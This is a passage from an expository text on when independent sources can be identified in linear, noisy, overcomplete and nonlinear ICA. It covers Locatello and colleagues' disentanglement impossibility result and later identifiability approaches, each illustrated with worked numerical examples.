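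The trade also means that the usual convention for scale is no longer enough to fix the columns of A. Without noise, setting the variance of every source to one fixes each column up to its sign. Forré points out that with noise, two models can both follow the convention and still have columns of different lengths. In the example, scaling the source to variance one gives a mixing coefficient of 0.58 in the first row and 0.73 in the second.

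With several microphones, less Gaussian variance can move between the noise and a source. A Gaussian part of variance v in a source with column a contributes v·aaᵀ to the covariance matrix of the recordings. Moving that part from the noise to the source therefore subtracts v·aaᵀ from the noise covariance, and the result must still be a valid covariance matrix. Suppose the noise in the two-microphone room has variance one at each microphone and is independent between them. The first voice, with column (2, 2), can then gain a Gaussian part of variance at most 0.125. At that limit, the remaining noise has variance 0.5 at each microphone and a correlation of −1 between them.

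Knowing that the noise at the two microphones is independent therefore rules out the trade, at least if the voices are evenly spread. Any Gaussian part in either voice would make the noise correlated, because the entries of both columns are positive, so the two contributions cannot cancel. Knowledge of the equipment, which the recordings alone do not supply, settles the distributions here.

### Sources with no Gaussian part

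Forré removes the remaining ambiguity by assuming more about the sources. He calls a variable Gaussian-free if it does not have the distribution of a sum of two independent variables, one of which is Gaussian with positive variance. Every source with an upper or lower limit is Gaussian-free, including an evenly spread one, because adding an independent Gaussian variable makes arbitrarily large positive and negative values possible. Some unbounded distributions are also Gaussian-free, such as the sharply peaked Laplace distribution, which researchers often use to model speech.

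Being Gaussian-free is a stronger requirement than being non-Gaussian. For example, a source could be the sum of a variable that is 1 or −1 with equal probability and an independent Gaussian variable of variance one. Its density has a single, flat-topped peak and is not Gaussian, so the theorem about mixing directions applies to it. But the source has a Gaussian part, so it is not Gaussian-free.

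Forré proves that every variable splits into a Gaussian-free part and an independent Gaussian part, and that the split is unique up to a shift. Characteristic functions show why the data determine this split. In the example with one microphone, the characteristic function of x is (sin t/t)·exp(−t²/4). Removing a Gaussian part of variance s² multiplies it by exp(s²t²/2). With s² = 0.5 this leaves sin t/t, the characteristic function of the evenly spread source. With s² = 0.6 it leaves (sin t/t)·exp(0.05t²), which is about −39 at t = 11. A characteristic function never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the recording contains no Gaussian part of variance 0.6. The same argument rules out every variance above 0.5, so the data determine that the largest removable Gaussian part has variance exactly 0.5.

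The theorem below allows any number of sources and any correlation in the noise, as long as the columns of A are linearly independent. If the sources in both models are Gaussian-free, their distributions agree up to order, shift and scale, and the noise has the same covariance matrix in both models. Only the top row of the table has a Gaussian-free source, so this assumption rules out the other two.

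If the true sources are Gaussian-free but the learned ones may not be, the learned distributions can differ from the true ones only by added Gaussian noise. Forré notes that this weaker result is the relevant one when comparing a candidate solution with known true sources.

The assumption that sources have no Gaussian part does not rule out any recordings, because moving a source's Gaussian part into the noise always gives a model that fits equally well. The recordings therefore cannot be used to test the assumption. If a speaker's voice contains a Gaussian hiss, a method that makes this assumption will attribute the hiss to the microphone and report the wrong distribution for the voice. The data determine the Gaussian-free part of each source, but not how the Gaussian part is divided between the sources and the noise.

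Unexpectedly, noise thus prevents exact recovery of the sources' individual values but not of their distributions, which can be learned exactly, up to shift and scale, from unlimited data if the sources are Gaussian-free.

### More sources than microphones

The same split occurs without noise when sources outnumber microphones, because no linear method can then recover the sources. Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019), in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP*, point out that one can still whiten the recordings, but the mixing matrix has more columns than rows, so its columns cannot all be at right angles. Whitening therefore no longer reduces the problem to finding a rotation.

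If no source is Gaussian and no column of the mixing matrix A is a multiple of another, the data determine A up to the order and scale of its columns, however many sources there are. Wang and Seigal credit this result to Eriksson and Koivunen.

Eriksson and Koivunen give an example with four sources and two microphones in which the data determine the mixing matrix but not the source distributions. The matrix has columns (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Suppose each source has a uniform part on [−1, 1], with variance 0.33, and there are two independent Gaussian variables with variance one. Adding one Gaussian to source 3 and the other to source 4 gives the same microphone signals as adding their sum to source 1 and their difference to source 2.

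| Source | Column | Variance with Gaussian parts in 3 and 4 | Variance with Gaussian parts in 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 1.33 | 0.33 |

In both models, each recording has variance 3 and the two recordings are uncorrelated. The non-Gaussian parts are identical, and the Gaussian parts affect the recordings only through the variances and the covariance, so the models are observationally equivalent. This is similar to the noise trade, but here Gaussian parts move between the sources instead of between the sources and the microphones.

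Such an exchange is possible only with enough sources. Two recordings have two variances and one covariance, which give three equations for the variances of the Gaussian parts. With four sources there are four unknowns, so the Gaussian parts can always change in some way that still satisfies the equations. With three sources whose columns are (2, 2), (3, 1) and (1, 3), the equations have a single solution, so no exchange is possible while the columns stay fixed. Nor is one possible when there are at least as many recordings as sources and the columns are linearly independent.

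A single Gaussian source, which is harmless when there are enough microphones, can spoil even the matrix when there are not. Wang and Seigal give a worked case with three sources and two microphones. Let s_1 and s_2 be independent exponential variables, which are never negative, and let r_1 and r_2 be independent Gaussian variables of variance one. One model has the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with sources s_1, s_2 − r_1 + r_2 and r_1 + r_2. Another has the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2), with sources s_1 + r_1, s_2 and r_2. Both give

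x_1 = s_1 + r_1 + r_2
x_2 = s_2 + 2r_2,

and in both the three sources are independent and only the last is Gaussian. The direction of the Gaussian source is (1, 1) in one model and (1, 2) in the other, and the recordings cannot say which is right.

Wang and Seigal work out exactly when this can happen. The mixing matrix is identifiable for every choice of sources with at most one Gaussian if no weighted sum of the matrices aaᵀ, one for each column a, equals bbᵀ for a vector b that is not parallel to any column. For all but exceptional matrices, p microphones are enough for p(p − 1)/2 sources, and never for more than one beyond that. The maximum is two sources for two microphones, four for three, and six for four. Whether the extra source is possible depends on p and, for some values of p, also on the matrix. With six microphones and 16 sources, some matrices are identifiable and others are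 not.

Now suppose that the model is fully known. Take the four columns from the table, with four sources evenly spread on [−1, 1] and no Gaussian parts, and let the microphones record 0.5 and 0.3. Source values of 0.5, 0.3, 0 and 0 would produce these readings, and so would 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.1, because two equations leave two of the four values free. The known distributions exclude any solution with a value outside [−1, 1], but source 3 could still be anything from −0.6 to 1. The remaining solutions are all equally likely because each source is evenly spread.

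Under other distributions, some candidates are more probable than others. If the sources had Laplace distributions of equal scale, the most probable values would be those with the smallest sum of absolute values. Podosinnikova and colleagues link this rule to sparse coding, which describes each observation with as few active components as possible. For example, the values 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 0.5, would be more probable than 0.5, 0.3, 0 and 0, which add up to 0.8. The most probable values are still a guess, and at many instants the true ones will be different. Podosinnikova and colleagues estimate only the mixing matrix and leave the source values for later work.

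## Why is matching the distributions not enough to recover the sources?

If the mixing is linear and noiseless and there are as many microphones as voices, finding independent components recovers the voices up to order and scale, as long as at most one voice is Gaussian. This does not hold for nonlinear mixing in general. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that if the mixing function is unrestricted, infinitely many sets of independent components fit the same data. They also showed how to construct families of such sets whose members differ by more than order and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that each component can then be transformed to have any chosen distribution. A model can therefore match the source distribution exactly without recovering the sources.

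### Independent components from any data

The basic construction is due to Darmois (1952), whose theorem also underlies linear ICA. It uses the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a variable falls at or below a given value. This probability is the value's rank as a fraction, so a rank of 0.8 means that 80% of the values are no higher. If we replace every value of a continuous variable by its rank, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because 10% of the values have ranks below 0.1, 20% have ranks below 0.2, and so on.

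For two recordings x_1 and x_2, the construction has two steps:

1. Let y_1 be the rank of x_1 among all values of x_1.
2. Let y_2 be the rank of x_2 among only those instants at which x_1 has its present value.

The second rank, y_2, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x_1. Since y_1 depends only on x_1, the two ranks are independent. With a third recording, one would rank x_3 among the instants that have the same values of x_1 and x_2, and so on. The steps are reversible, because y_1 determines x_1, and x_1 and y_2 together determine x_2. The reverse procedure can therefore serve as a mixing function, with the ranks as its sources.

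In the two-microphone room, with both voices spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, voices of 1 and 0.5 produce recordings of 3.5 and 2.5. The first recording has rank 0.82 among all of the first microphone's recordings. The second has rank 0.72 among the second microphone's recordings at instants when the first records 3.5. Stretching these ranks to run from −1.73 to 1.73 gives learned sources of 1.09 and 0.75, which differ from the voices. Yet over all instants, the learned sources computed this way have exactly the same joint distribution as the voices.

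If the second voice then falls to 0 while the first stays at 1, both microphones record 2, and the learned sources become 0.66 and 0.97. Both learned sources changed although only one voice did, so both are entangled.

Comon's theorem still holds here, because no matrix turns these learned sources back into the recordings. A listener who knew that the room mixes voices linearly could reject them for that reason, but would have no reason to if the mixing could be any invertible function.

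The construction also gives a different answer if it starts with the second microphone or with an arbitrary combination of the recordings. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the result absurd because independence alone would allow any observed variable to count as an independent component. In the room, the first microphone's raw signal would count, although it mixes both voices. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* adds that the construction produces independent components even when the true sources were dependent, so finding independent components is no evidence that independent sources produced the data.

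### Maps that leave the distribution unchanged

Applying a measure-preserving map to the true sources can also produce wrong ones, because the map changes individual source values but leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Rotating equal-variance Gaussian sources is a linear example, and nonlinear mixing allows many more.

One example uses two independent Gaussian sources with mean zero and variance one, and rotates each point (z_1, z_2) about the origin by an angle, in radians, equal to its distance from the origin. A point at distance 1 rotates by about 57 degrees and a point at distance 2 by about 115. The table covers values of the first source from 0 to 3, with the second fixed at 0.

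| True sources | New coordinates |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0.54, 0.84) |
| (2, 0) | (−0.83, 1.82) |
| (3, 0) | (−2.97, 0.42) |

Rotating each point by an angle equal to its distance from the origin turns a straight line into a spiral but leaves the distribution unchanged, just as a rotation by a fixed angle does. Each thin ring of points turns rigidly, keeps its radius, and stays evenly filled, so the new coordinates are again independent Gaussians with variance one. A decoder that turns each point back and then applies the true mixing function produces the same observations as before. The same holds if the angle is twice the distance, the distance squared, or any other smooth function of the distance.

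One might hope to escape by choosing sources that are not Gaussian, as in linear ICA. But a map that *Independent mechanism analysis* calls the "rotated-Gaussian" map works for any independent sources with smooth densities, and it also works for the evenly spread voices. It has four steps, which we can follow for voices of 1 and 0.5:

1. Replace each voice by its rank, which gives 0.79 and 0.64.
2. Replace each rank by the standard Gaussian value that has the same rank, which gives 0.80 and 0.37.
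3. Take the sum and the difference of these values and divide each by √2, which gives 0.83 and 0.31.
4. Reverse the first two steps, which gives 1.03 and 0.42.

If the second voice changes from 0.5 to −0.5, the result changes from (1.03, 0.42) to (0.42, 1.03). Each new coordinate again depends on both voices. ICA can rule out the plain sum and difference of the voices, but not these coordinates, because mixing the voices as Gaussian values and then converting back leaves each coordinate evenly spread between −1.73 and 1.73 and independent of the other.

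### Two limits on the ambiguity

*Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2023) proves a general rule that covers these examples. A model specifies a class of allowed decoders and a class of allowed source distributions. Suppose that two versions of the model, with decoders f_a and f_b, give the same distribution of x. Decoding a source value z from the first version with f_a and then applying the inverse of f_b gives f_b⁻¹(f_a(z)), the source value that the second version assigns to the same observation.

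This map from one version's sources to the other's must be a combination of two allowed decoders, as the formula requires, and must carry one allowed source distribution to another. Conversely, any map that meets both conditions connects two observationally equivalent versions. The remaining ambiguity is therefore exactly the set of maps that both the decoder class and the class of source distributions allow. Narrowing either class can shrink this set.

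Xi and Bloem-Reddy assume that the decoders are invertible and all have the same range, and that any noise has a known, fixed distribution. Their theorem doesn't cover shifting Gaussian variance between a voice and its microphone's noise, because that is possible only when the noise strength is unknown.

They use the theorem to explain why ICA leaves the scale of each source undetermined, while factor analysis, which is also linear, leaves rotations undetermined but not scale. Factor analysis fixes the source distribution in advance, as independent Gaussians with variance one. Rotating these sources preserves that distribution, but doubling one of them does not. ICA does not fix the source distribution, so a source with twice the spread is just as acceptable. A rotation that mixes non-Gaussian sources is not acceptable, because it makes them dependent.

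The same reasoning extends to nonlinear decoders.

| Model | Allowed decoders | Allowed source distributions | Ambiguity that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | Matrices | Independent Gaussians with variance one | Rotations and reflections |
| Linear ICA | Invertible matrices | Any independent, non-Gaussian sources | Reordering and rescaling |
| Nonlinear, distribution free | Any invertible function | Any independent sources | Elementwise reparametrisations, and blends such as Darmois's |
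| Nonlinear, distribution fixed | Any invertible function | One chosen distribution | Every measure-preserving map |

The last two rows show why knowing the source distribution helps so little. Fixing that distribution rules out most elementwise reparametrisations, such as cubing evenly spread voices, but those changes already kept the voices separate. It doesn't rule out the blends in the four-step example above, because they match the required distribution exactly.

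A standard VAE belongs in the last row. Replacing its usual Gaussian with a more unusual distribution is unlikely to help, because Xi and Bloem-Reddy note that it is very difficult to construct a distribution that only the identity map preserves. They instead obtain models with no ambiguity by restricting the decoder or by fixing several source distributions at once.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the model is used. Suppose two laboratories fit the same images of an object whose horizontal and vertical positions are independent Gaussians. The first recovers the positions, and the second recovers the spiral version. If both decode the code (1, 0), the first gets an object one unit to the right of centre, and the second gets one 0.54 units to the right and 0.84 below. If both then raise the first coordinate to 2, a common way to demonstrate disentanglement, the second laboratory's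 object moves to the left and further down. Other uses are less sensitive to ambiguity. For example, Xi and Bloem-Reddy note that an elementwise reparametrisation doesn't change the result of testing whether an observed variable is independent of a learned source.

### The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues

In 2017 and 2018, researchers proposed several VAE variants meant to disentangle images without labels. Most added a penalty that pushed the learned coordinates towards independence. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, applied the older result about nonlinear ICA to these methods and then tested them on a large scale.

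Locatello and colleagues prove that, for any two or more independent sources whose joint distribution has a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve that distribution while making each new coordinate depend on every source at almost every point. The proof uses the four steps above, but replaces the sum and difference with any orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries. They give a formula that produces infinitely many of these matrices in any dimension.

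Suppose that some method, using only observations, returns a perfectly disentangled representation of the sources z. By the theorem, a second model with sources ẑ gives the same distribution of x, and every coordinate of ẑ depends on all of z. The method gets the same input in either case, so it returns the same representation, which is entangled with respect to ẑ. The method therefore fails if the second model is the true one, and nothing in the data indicates which model is true.

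Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that this is consistent with Hyvärinen and Pajunen's results and describe the explicit construction of completely entangled sources as the main novelty. They conclude that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without inductive biases, meaning assumptions that lead a method to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. The method needs such a preference, and the preference must suit the process that generated the data.

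### More than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues compared six VAE variants: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II. They trained each variant on seven sets of images at six strengths of its penalty, with 50 random seeds (the numbers that set the starting weights and other chance elements of training) for each combination, which made 12,600 models. The images were mostly simple synthetic scenes whose true sources are known, such as a white shape at varying positions, sizes and angles. All the models had the same network architecture and ten learned coordinates, and the researchers rated each model with six scores that compare the coordinates with the true sources.

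On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one, and no method was consistently better than the others.

Stronger penalties generally made the coordinates of codes sampled from the encoder's distribution less correlated, as intended. In practice, though, researchers use the mean of that distribution as the representation, and its coordinates generally became more correlated as the penalty grew. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises correlations between the coordinates of the mean.

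Someone without labels would also need a way to tell good runs from bad ones. Locatello and colleagues tried quantities that need no labels, including the reconstruction error and the evidence lower bound, and found no clear relation to the disentanglement scores. They also chose the method and penalty strength on one labeled data set and applied them to another. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen setting did at least as well as a random one, so a useless rule would score about 50%.

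| Setting chosen using | Tested on the same data set | Tested on a random data set |
|---|---|---|
| The same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| A random score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Choosing a setting carefully therefore helped a good deal only when labels were already available, and even then it could not identify the good random seeds.

Finally, they tested a common argument for disentanglement, that it lets later models learn from fewer examples. For each representation, they divided a classifier's accuracy after training on 100 examples by its accuracy after training on 10,000. They found that higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with a higher ratio, but they advise caution because the models they tested did not disentangle reliably.

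The experiment does not test the theorem directly, because the theorem concerns exact fits to unlimited data, while the scores came from networks trained imperfectly on finite data. Those limits could also scatter the scores. The six penalty strengths were fixed in advance, and some methods might have done better with other values. But the findings held up in a larger version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), which covers more than 14,000 models, eight data sets and seven scores.

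### Why some methods succeed anyway

Some of these models did disentangle the sources. If entangled solutions are always available, why does training not always end in one?

The theorem proves that entangled solutions exist, but not that training will find them. In *Disentanglement and Causality in Representation Learning*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pisa, Massidda and Bacciu built an entangled twin of a trained VAE by inserting one of Locatello and colleagues' maps after the encoder and its inverse before the decoder. Both networks had a loss of 89.6392, with a difference of less than one part in a hundred million, and their reconstructions were practically identical, so the loss provided no basis for preferring the original. But the twin needed two components that an ordinary VAE doesn't have, and it may be hard or impossible for a network to represent the same solution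 without them.

One cause of such a preference is the encoder's design. Every encoder in the study output a separate mean and variance for each coordinate, so it could not represent correlated errors between coordinates. Suppose that an image determines the first source up to an error of variance 0.01 and the second up to an independent error of variance 0.25. If the model replaces the sources with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, the two errors have a covariance of −0.12. The encoder cannot represent this covariance, which lowers the evidence lower bound for that image by about 0.96. Training therefore favours the unblended model, even though both models give the same distribution of images.

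This preference depends on the data as well as the network. If the image determined both sources equally well, the errors would stay uncorrelated after blending and the bound would not change. If the true sources were such blends, the same preference would lead the model away from them. Massidda and Bacciu credit the success of these VAE variants to inductive biases, though they stress that such biases give no formal guarantee. The impossibility result is compatible with these practical successes because the architecture and data can supply assumptions that the loss leaves out. But when those assumptions are unstated, a user cannot check whether they hold for a new data set.

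### Adding what independence lacks

Locatello and colleagues recommended moving away from purely unsupervised learning on unordered data, towards settings with interaction, grouped observations or a time order. Researchers had already begun developing theory for some of these settings. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, the first proof that sources can be recovered after general nonlinear mixing probably dates from 2014. It applied to time series and required the sources to differ in how strongly their present values predict later ones. Proofs from 2016 and 2017 relaxed this requirement in different ways.

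Time helps because a false solution must satisfy more conditions. Darmois's construction makes y_1 and y_2 independent at the same instant, but it does not ensure that y_2 is independent of the value y_1 had a moment earlier. True independent sources satisfy both conditions. Schell and Oberhauser (2021), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals*, prove that independent signals with sufficiently rich dependence over time can be recovered from any smooth enough invertible mixture, up to their order and a monotone function of each.

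Changes in the source distribution have a similar effect. Suppose that two Gaussian voices both have variance 1 in the first minute of a recording, but the first voice has variance 4 in the second minute. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are independent in the first minute but have a covariance of 1.5 in the second, so comparing the two minutes rules out this blend. The additional variable in the model of Khemakhem and colleagues works in the same way. Hyvärinen and colleagues suggest that such a variable could be time, the index of a subject in a biomedical study, or the index of a country in an international one. In the simplest of these models, however, only the square of each source can be recovered, which would give a voice's distance from zero but not its sign.

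Other researchers use pairs of observations that share some of their sources, or restrict the mixing function instead of the sources. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had already restricted the mixing function in 1999. They proved that, for two sources, the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing function is conformal (angle-preserving) and meets some other conditions. They conjectured that the rotation is also determined except in degenerate cases, much as in linear ICA.

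It is hard to find a restriction on the mixing function that is strong enough to be useful but still allows realistic mixing. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that any function preserving both lengths and angles at every point can only be a rotation or reflection plus a shift, which rules out nonlinear mixing. *Independent mechanism analysis* proposes a looser condition, that changes in different sources should move the observation in perpendicular directions, as Galperin and Köthe require of learned coordinates. The idea is that the sources' effects are not tuned to one another, just as speakers in a room do not adjust their positions to suit one another. This condition excludes many of Darmois's solutions, in which the first recording depends on only one of the learned sources while the second depends on both.

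## How can sources be disentangled while their distributions stay unknown?

A nonlinear decoder can hide any elementwise reparametrisation, as it did when cubes replaced the two evenly spread voices. Let h apply an invertible function h_i to each source z_i. The new sources are z′ = h(z), and the new mixing function f′ undoes h before it applies f, so

f′(z′) = f(h⁻¹(h(z))) = f(z) = x.

The two models agree on every single observation.

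This freedom is enough to give a continuous source any continuous marginal distribution. One can replace each value with its rank, then replace each rank with the value that has that rank in the desired distribution.

Suppose each picture in a set shows a car z metres from the left edge, where z has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The share of cars closer than z is given by the rank function h(z) = 1 − exp(−z). The new source h(z) is uniform between 0 and 1, because it is below any number u in that range exactly when z is below −ln(1 − u), which happens with probability u. A new decoder that receives u = h(z) and draws the car −ln(1 − u) metres from the edge produces the same pictures as before. Converting the ranks to Gaussian values gives a third description of these pictures.

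| Distance z (exponential) | Uniform version | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 2.47 |

A car at 5 metres is an outlier on the original scale, but on the uniform scale its value is 0.993, close to the 0.950 of a car at 3 metres.

Standardising the sources does not remove the ambiguity. Requiring a mean of zero and a variance of one fixes their offset and scale, but distributions of many shapes meet both requirements. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) proves a similar result for a family of models that leaves the source distribution open. Almost everywhere in that family, a change in the source distribution can compensate for any sufficiently small change in the other parameters. The original and changed source distributions can also agree on any finite list of moments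 (averages of a variable's powers) chosen in advance.

Discrete sources are different because an invertible function can only rename their values. If a source is the type of vehicle, with 60% cars and 40% lorries, the names may change but the percentages stay the same.

### What survives

A continuous invertible function of one variable always increases or always decreases. An increasing h_i preserves the rank of every value, while a decreasing one reverses the ranks, so a rank of 0.8 becomes 0.2. A disentangled model therefore recovers the order of each source's values, though possibly reversed.

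The copula of the sources is the joint distribution of their ranks. It describes how the sources depend on one another but contains no information about their individual marginals. Applying an increasing function to a source leaves the copula unchanged, and applying a decreasing one only reflects it, so a disentangled model of continuous sources recovers the copula up to reordering and reflection.

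Two Gaussian sources with a correlation of 0.8 are both above their medians about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for independent sources. If we replace each source by its exponential, the correlation falls to 0.71, but the share stays at 40% because the exponential of a number is above its median exactly when the number is. If a model learns one of the sources with its sign reversed, the share becomes 10%. We can therefore recover the dependence between the sources' ranks from a disentangled model, up to such reversals, but not their ordinary correlation coefficient.

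This argument again applies only to continuous sources. *Identifiability and inference for copula-based semiparametric models for random vectors* (2023) points out that when the sources are discrete, copulas from different families may fit the same joint distribution, so neither the copula nor its parameters have a clear interpretation.

### Assumptions that ignore the marginals

By Xi and Bloem-Reddy's theorem, the remaining ambiguity consists of the maps that both the allowed decoders and the allowed source distributions permit. Disentangling sources without knowing their marginals therefore requires an assumption that rules out maps that mix the sources but permits every elementwise reparametrisation. Researchers have found several such assumptions. Replacing z_1 with h_1(z_1) preserves each of them, so none can reveal the marginals.

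| Assumption | Effect of replacing z_1 by h_1(z_1) | Effect of blending z_1 and z_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two observations have the same z_1 | The values still match | They differ if z_2 differs |
| Each source adds its own part to the observation | Still one part per source | Some parts need both new coordinates |
| Some recordings do not depend on z_1 | They still do not | They may depend on every new coordinate |
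| Sources move the observation at right angles | Same directions, different speeds | The directions are usually no longer perpendicular |
| Every combination of source values occurs | Still true | Usually false |
| The density jumps at a fixed value of z_1 | The jump moves to a new fixed value | The jump follows a slanted or curved line |

Models with an additional observed variable, such as time, can also reach this level of recovery if the sources change with that variable in certain ways.

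### Pairs that share some sources

Most things stay the same between two neighbouring frames of a video. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) builds a model on this idea. The model draws all the sources and produces one image, then redraws k of them, keeps the rest, and produces a second image. The learner receives both images but no information about which sources changed.

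Such pairs would make a blend detectable. If exactly one source changes in each pair, the learned model must also keep one of its two coordinates fixed. The four-step blend of two voices fails this requirement, because changing only the second voice from 0.5 to −0.5 moved both learned coordinates.

With more sources, comparing pairs that share different sets of sources isolates each one. If the sources are position, colour and lighting, and one of them changes in each pair, some pairs share position and colour while others share position and lighting. The learned coordinate that stays fixed in both kinds of pair can depend only on position. The theorem therefore requires that, for each source, two possible sets of shared sources have only that source in common. It also assumes independent, continuous sources, a smooth invertible decoder and a known k. Any model that meets these assumptions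 and matches the distribution of the pairs recovers each source up to reordering and an invertible function.

In practice k may be unknown or vary. Ada-GVAE, proposed by Locatello and colleagues, compares the encoder's output distributions for the two images, one coordinate at a time. It sets a threshold at the midpoint between the largest and smallest difference, treats the coordinates below it as shared, and averages the two images' distributions for each of those coordinates.

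The researchers trained 6,000 models on pairs and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised ones on five data sets, including one of real robot arm images. The paired models scored clearly higher on disentanglement. They remained competitive even when the researchers used labels to pick the best unsupervised models but picked the paired ones by reconstruction loss alone. Results were better when fewer sources changed. Some older methods need to be told which source changed, and they did worse when the researchers named one changed source but others had changed too.

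The researchers made the pairs by redrawing the known sources of benchmark data, so the central assumption held by construction. They acknowledge that the theorem's conditions may fail in practice. Part of the assumption can be tested, at least with unlimited data. If one of three continuous sources changes, it takes four numbers to describe a pair, and if all three change, it takes six. A slight camera shake between frames would raise this count. The test does not show that the fixed quantities are the ones a user had in mind. For example, if the pairs keep a colour's hue and change its saturation, the method will recover hue and not the amount of red.

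### Sources that add up

Other approaches use single observations and restrict the decoder. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study decoders of the form

f(z) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + ... ,

where each f_i produces a whole image from one source or one block of sources. A scene with two balls on a black background fits this form, with the two coordinates of each ball as a block.

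Suppose the first source, z_1, contributes its square to the brightness of a pixel. Replacing z_1 by the blend (a + b)/√2 turns the square into a²/2 + ab + b²/2. The term ab cannot be written as a function of a plus a function of b, so the additivity assumption rules out the blend unless another source's contribution cancels that term. If every f_i is linear, no such product appears, and any invertible matrix can blend the sources. The theorem therefore requires the parts to be sufficiently nonlinear. A learned additive decoder that reconstructs the data exactly then recovers the blocks, up to reordering and an invertible function of each block. In the scene with two balls, the model separates the balls but may mix the horizontal and vertical position of each one. If every block holds a single source, the sources are fully disentangled.

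The theorem assumes very little about the distribution of the sources. They may depend on one another, and some combinations of their values may never occur. Lachapelle and colleagues show that an additive decoder trained on scenes in which the balls are never both high can still generate a scene in which both are. In their simulations, a decoder without the additive structure neither separated the sources nor produced the unseen combinations.

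Real images often violate additivity. When one ball partly hides another, for example, the image is not the sum of the two balls' contributions. The decoders researchers commonly use to separate objects are not additive either, because they assign pixels to objects with masks that depend on all the objects at once. If the contributions multiply, taking the logarithm of the data makes them additive.

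If no additive decoder can reconstruct the data, the true decoder is not additive. But a perfect fit does not prove that it is additive, because the true sources might be a blend of the ones in the additive model. The other restrictions on decoders can also be disproved by a failure to fit the data, but not proved by a perfect fit.

### Sparse and diverse influence

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diverse Dictionary Learning* that the pattern of which sources affect which observations can separate sources under basic conditions, such as a smooth and invertible decoder. Given two groups of observations, sources that affect both groups can be separated from those that affect only one, and sources exclusive to one group can be separated from those exclusive to the other. For example, suppose there are three voices and four microphones, where two microphones pick up only the first and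 second voices and the other two pick up only the second and third. The result then isolates all three voices, each up to an invertible function. It isolates neither voice when there are two voices and two microphones that each pick up both.

If two speakers reach exactly the same microphones, their voices can stay mixed with each other but separate from the rest. Zheng and colleagues also prove that the data determine the pattern of influence, up to relabelling the sources. To find it, they train with a penalty that favours few connections. They concede that researchers can rarely verify the assumptions behind such guarantees, so they ask what can still be recovered when the pattern is too uniform to separate every source.

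*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) allows every source to affect every observed feature, provided that the sources' effects differ enough. Roughly, each source must strongly raise one feature and strongly lower another, and dominate the other sources in both, so there must be at least two observed features per source. The method looks for an autoencoder that reconstructs the data exactly and whose decoder coordinates have effects that are as spread out as possible, measured by the volume that the decoder's derivatives span. A cap on each feature's total sensitivity to the coordinates keeps this volume finite.

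A small example shows how this criterion penalises blending. Suppose the first source raises feature 1 and lowers feature 2, and the second raises feature 3 and lowers feature 4, all at a rate of 1. With a cap of 1 on each feature's total sensitivity, the volume is 2. If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, each feature responds to both new coordinates at a rate of 0.71, for a total of 1.41, which exceeds the cap. To meet it, the model has to stretch its coordinates until each rate is 0.5, which reduces the volume to 1. The blended model reconstructs the data equally well but scores lower on the criterion.

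Nguyen and Fu prove that the best solution recovers each source up to reordering and an invertible function, without assuming that the sources are independent. In simulations, they scored how well some function of each coordinate reproduces its source, where 1 is perfect. With five sources and 60 features, their method scored 0.87 on the hardest mixtures, against 0.60 for a sparsity penalty and 0.47 for a plain autoencoder. With three sources, its score fell from 0.90 with 40 features to 0.64 with five features, where the plain autoencoder scored 0.61.

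They also tried a simulator of gene activity in which five regulatory proteins control 178 genes, and recovered each protein's level in a separate coordinate. Regulatory proteins activate some genes and repress others, so the assumption is at least plausible there. A researcher can compare the number of features with the presumed number of sources, but can't directly check the rest of the condition, because it concerns derivatives with respect to unobserved sources.

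### Perpendicular effects and complete combinations

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* defines a measure of how badly a decoder violates its perpendicularity condition. In the linear case, one multiplies the lengths of the mixing columns, divides by the absolute value of the determinant, and takes the logarithm. The result is zero if the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. For the two-microphone room, the lengths are 2.83 and 3.16 and the determinant has absolute value 4, which gives 0.80. Doubling the unit of the first voice doubles both its column and the determinant, so the result is still 0.80. For nonlinear decoders, one averages the same quantity over all source values, and no elementwise reparametrisation changes this average.

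The measure separated true from false solutions in the experiments. For 1,000 random mixing functions that satisfied the condition, the false solutions built by Darmois's method all had values well above zero. Penalising the measure during training also brought the learned sources closer to the true ones. But the paper does not fully prove identifiability.

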